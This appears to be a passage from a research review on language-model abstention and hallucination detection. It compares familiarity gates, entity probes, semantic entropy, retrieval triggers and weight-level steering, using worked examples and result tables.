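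Another option is to leave the cutoff out of training. Damani and colleagues (2025) have the model answer and state its confidence, and reward it for being right and for a good Brier score. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* compares its own method with this one. The reward for being right, $w$, has to be large enough. Suppose the model loses the squared error of its stated confidence. If its answer has chance $p$ of being right and it honestly states that confidence, it scores $wp - p(1-p)$ on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores exactly 0. With $w = 0.5$ and $p = 0.3$, the honest answer scores −0.06, so the deliberately wrong answer is better. With $w = 1$, the honest answer scores $p^2$, which is never negative. After training, the user can choose a cutoff to suit the occasion, though this is useful only if the stated confidence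 has enough distinct values.

### Over-abstention on half-known names

If the signal is binary, the model should either answer all questions about a lower-league player or decline them all. If it is graded, a stricter cutoff should make the model stop answering questions about the least-known players first. On the two-stage view, developers should be able to recover those answers by loosening the cutoff.

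The last prediction has the most support. Preference training recovered many of the answers that Llama 2 7B had withheld, and a number in the prompt was enough to move the cutoff in the model trained on ten levels. The graded prediction fits how abstention changed with strictness in that experiment. The strict label led Llama 2 7B to decline 43% of the questions it consistently knew, which is hard to explain on the binary view because a clean switch in the right place would have let the model answer nearly all of them. A noisy switch, or one that training connected badly, could still produce that figure.

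All of this evidence concerns questions, but the three views are about entities. The difference matters most for entities the model knows only partly. Suppose a model can answer four of ten questions about a lower-league player, and it gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and scores 0 for abstaining. If it relies only on how familiar his name is, it has to treat all ten questions alike. Answering them all scores $4 - 6 = -2$, so it does best to abstain on all ten, even though it knows four of the answers. A more finely graded familiarity signal wouldn't help. To score 4, the model would need a signal of whether it knows the particular fact.

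This may be why abstention training tends to make models decline questions they could answer. The version of Llama that Cheang and colleagues trained to abstain on unassociated hallucinations also declined many questions it had previously got right. If these refusals were mostly about half-known names, the model had learned to abstain based on how familiar the name was. Noisy labels would be a better explanation if the refusals were equally common for famous and obscure people.

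An experiment could test this with the ten-level method. Researchers would choose people about whom the model can recall zero to ten of ten facts, train it to follow a stated confidence target, and then recheck which facts it can recall. They would then lower the target step by step and record when the model starts to answer each question. On the two-stage view, a model that answers a question at a strict target should also answer it at a more lenient one. If the model starts answering all ten questions about a person at the same target, the decision depends on the person's name, and the order in which this happens for different people would show whether familiarity is graded. If the model knows four of the facts about a person and starts answering those questions well before the other six, it is using something more specific than familiarity.

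## What each view means for catching false answers at run time

Developers can also check for errors while the model runs, without changing its weights. A gate does this by measuring the familiarity signal at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer. Depending on the signal, the system lets the model answer from memory, looks up the answer, or abstains. Bielik itself never abstains, but a gate could stop it from inventing a career for Roman Lewandowicz by supplying the cutoff that the model lacks.

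### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose questions fall into four equal bands of familiarity, and the model gets 10%, 40%, 70% and 90% of them right. The table shows the risk when the system answers the most familiar questions first. It also shows the risk for a two-valued signal that separates the top two bands from the bottom two, and for an ideal signal that ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

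| Coverage | Graded familiarity | Two-valued familiarity | Ideal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 75% | 33% | 38% | 30% |
| 100% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

The two-valued signal can produce only the second and last rows. The system would have to choose at random among questions with the same value to reach the other two. A developer who can accept errors in 10% of answers could use the graded signal for a quarter of the questions, but could not use the two-valued signal at all.

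The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Averaging the four rows gives 28% for the graded signal, 31% for the two-valued one and 19% for the ideal one, compared with 47.5% for a useless signal. The two-valued signal gives most of the improvement that the graded one does, so a good AURC is weak evidence that the model's sense of knowing an entity is graded. In this example, a signal about individual answers would help more than a finer measure of familiarity.

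### Testing a familiarity gate

Brzezinka compared a familiarity gate with several detectors that need a finished answer, using 240 real and 80 invented entities for each of four models. The gate was a probe trained on other entities.

Its strongest competitor was semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The model answers the same question several times, and another program groups the answers that mean the same thing. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then

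$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

If three of five answers give a player's birthplace as Kraków, one gives Łódź and one gives Gdańsk, $H$ is 0.95. It is 0 if all five are the same and 1.61 if all five differ. Different wordings of the same answer don't raise $H$.

Semantic entropy was much worse than the probe at separating real from invented names, with an AUROC of 0.477 to 0.750 compared with at least 0.859. But it had the better average AURC for predicting errors.

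| Model | Familiarity probe | Semantic entropy | No gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.841 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.712 | 0.381 | 0.600 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.923 | 0.944 | 0.978 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.852 | 0.811 | 0.922 |
| Average | 0.797 | 0.708 | 0.835 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from Gemma-4. Without it, the averages are 0.825 and 0.817. Gemma-4 was the only model that abstained, and the judge scored about 88% of its abstentions as correct.

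Counting abstentions as correct distorts the result. Suppose a model abstains on eight of ten obscure athletes and describes the other two wrongly. It describes all ten famous athletes, three of them correctly. The model then scores 80% on the obscure athletes and 30% on the famous ones, so a gate that admits the famous names appears to select the worse group, even though that group contains all the correct descriptions. Semantic entropy benefits from the same scoring, because five abstentions all mean the same thing and so look like a confident answer.

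When Brzezinka counted only the questions that Gemma-4 answered, the model's error rate was 90% and none of the gates separated right answers from wrong ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show that semantic entropy is generally better than a familiarity gate.

Neither method made the other models reliable. Bielik was right about only 16% of the entities, partly because a quarter of them don't exist. If $p$ is the share of right answers, a perfect gate has an AURC of about $1 - p + p\ln p$, which is 0.55 for Bielik. The probe lowered Bielik's AURC from 0.84 to 0.70, about half the possible improvement.

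### When to look something up

A gate can also send unfamiliar questions to a search system, which finds documents for the model to read before it answers. Suppose answers based on a search are right 80% of the time, and avoiding the delay and expense of a search is worth losing 5 percentage points of accuracy. The system should then search whenever the model's chance of being right without searching is below 75%.

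In the example with four bands, a system with a graded signal would search on questions in the lower three bands, for an average value of 0.79 per question. With a two-valued signal, it would search only on the lower two, because the upper two average 80% accuracy, and the average value would be 0.78. Searching on every question would give 0.75. A coarse signal loses less value here than when the only alternative to answering is to abstain, because an unnecessary search still usually produces a right answer.

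Systems differ in what triggers a search. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists the entity's popularity, low token probabilities in a draft, the model's internal states, and special tokens the model learns to produce when it needs a search. It also warns that retrieval can add uncertainty when the documents are irrelevant or conflict with one another.

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, instead count how often the entities in a question appear in training text, and their system searches if the average count is below 1,000. They argue that the decision to search is inherently binary, so the system doesn't need a continuous estimate of confidence. But the count behind that decision is graded, and the cutoff turns it into a yes or no, as the two-stage view describes.

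Their results hardly changed for cutoffs from 1,000 to 10 million. This may be partly because a single common name can dominate the average. If a question includes a footballer with 50 mentions and a country with 10 million, the average is about 5 million, and the footballer's obscurity has almost no effect.

The system makes a second check while the model writes. If a sentence connects two entities that never appear near each other in the training text, the system searches and has the model rewrite the sentence. With both checks, the share of exactly correct answers from OLMo 2 models was 5 to 12 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. On one test, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 33%, compared with 25% with a method that reads internal states. The comparison can't show that frequency is a better gate than familiarity, because the second check may account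 for much of the gain.

### Flagging invented names in long answers

A gate makes one decision for a whole answer, but a long biography can mix real clubs with invented ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them.

The researchers asked models for detailed answers on many subjects, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each entity as supported or not. In a sample of 50, a person agreed with 84% of the labels. When they inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

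The probes read each token's hidden state near the top of the model, and an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. The main probes learned from about 25,000 labelled answers. One version was only a linear probe, while the other also trained adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Semantic entropy |
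|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Long medical answers | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Maths problems | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The maths problems had no entities to recognise, so the probes must detect more than unfamiliar names. The probes also worked almost as well on text from other models as on text from their own model, with AUROC usually within 0.02 to 0.04.

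The better probe found about 70% of the invented entities in long answers, at a setting that wrongly flags 10% of real ones. In a biography with 40 real entities and 10 invented ones, it would flag about seven invented entities and four real ones. With 48 real entities and two invented ones, it would flag one or two invented entities and about five real ones, so most of its warnings would be false.

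Obeso and colleagues also made the system stop and abstain whenever any token's score passed a threshold. On a set of difficult factual questions, Llama normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold made its remaining answers more accurate, but reducing false answers meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too large for practical use.

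Later work has tried more flexible probes. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report that a small neural network raised the AUROC on long factual answers from 0.90 to 0.95, but their AUROC and accuracy columns are identical, so at least one column is probably wrong. The share of invented entities found at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%.

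### Before or after the answer

| Signal | When the system reads it | Extra cost | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity probe | Before the answer | Very small | Invented and obscure names in the question | False claims about familiar names |
| Entity probe | During the answer | Very small | Invented names, dates and citations | False links between real entities |
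| Semantic entropy | After several answers | Several full answers | Guesses that change each time | The same false answer every time |

In one set of timings from *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), a probe took 1 to 7 milliseconds, while generating an answer took 4.3 seconds. Sampling five answers takes about five times as much computation as sampling one, although a system can generate them in parallel. A gate can also save the computation needed to write an answer that the system would discard.

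Sampling takes extra compute but doesn't reliably improve detection. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Averaged over question-answering tasks, a supervised probe that read the answer's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81 in the four main models, while semantic entropy had 0.59 to 0.66. No type of detector was best in every setting.

A probe may also lose little by reading the signal before the model answers. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) added a few trainable vectors to the model's input to make its hidden states easier for a probe to read. Their probe read those states before the answer and beat an ordinary probe that read them afterward in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The two probes differed in design as well as timing, so this doesn't show that the answer adds no information. When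 the researchers trained their probe on two datasets and tested it on a third, its AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.63.

Some published detectors score highly because of how researchers built the tests. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that four of six common datasets put the correct answer in the prompt. On one of them, a program that only compared the wording of answers scored 0.98 without using a language model. On a dataset without this flaw, two supervised probes scored 0.91 for Llama 3.3 70B. On another, which tests whether answers are faithful to retrieved documents, nearly every method was close to chance. Sending an unfamiliar question to search may therefore replace an error that a gate could predict with one that current detectors can't detect.

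### Building steering into the weights

Developers can use the same signal to change the model once, instead of running a detector alongside it. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* by training one layer to reproduce the effect of steering.

They asked the model each question ten times and called it known if at least seven answers were right and unknown if at least seven were wrong. They discarded the rest. If $\bar{a}_k$ and $\bar{a}_u$ are the average hidden states for the two groups, the target for an unknown question with hidden state $a$ is

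$$t = a + \alpha(\bar{a}_u - \bar{a}_k)$$

Known questions get the same push in the opposite direction. The layer learns to produce these targets, so the trained model needs no steering at run time. The table gives the results on questions outside the training set.

| | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts unknown questions | 74% | 23% | 51% | 32% |
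| Declines known questions | 18% | 19% | 8% | 12% |
| Accuracy on known questions | 91% | 84% | 96% | 90% |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced attempts on unknown PopQA questions to 24%, almost as large a reduction as CASAL's. CASAL's main advantage is efficiency, since it needed only 640 examples to match other methods trained on 12,800.

If the layer reproduces its targets exactly, the gap between the two group averages grows by a factor of $1 + 2\alpha$, so it triples when $\alpha = 1$. This training could make a graded signal look much more like a switch, so a clean separation in the trained model would be weak evidence that the original signal was binary. Yang and colleagues also left out the half-known questions and tested only short answers, so their results can't show how the method handles questions about a lower-league player. Unlike a gate, the trained layer has no cutoff that a user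 can adjust.

### Familiar names and little-documented people

A familiarity gate lets through associated hallucinations and the false claim that Lewandowski won a world championship. An entity probe may miss them too because, as Obeso and colleagues point out, a claim that wrongly connects two real entities contains no invented entity to flag. Checking whether Lewandowski and the championship appear together in training text would not help either, since footballers and titles often appear together.

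A similar gap appears in *Route to Remember* (2026), which tested ways for AI agents to choose between two kinds of memory. One probe had an AUROC of 0.918 for detecting whether a question was answerable, but only 0.516, about the same as guessing, for detecting whether the model was wrong.

Searching for evidence on each claim could catch the invented championship. But Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches, so searching is too slow to do while the model writes.

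The opposite problem affects people and places with little written about them. Brzezinka warns that a familiarity gate abstains on them more often. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions about famous footballers correctly and 30 of 100 about lower-league players. A gate that blocks the lower-league questions prevents 70 false answers but also withholds 30 true ones. Search may help least with these players, because there are fewer documents about them to find.
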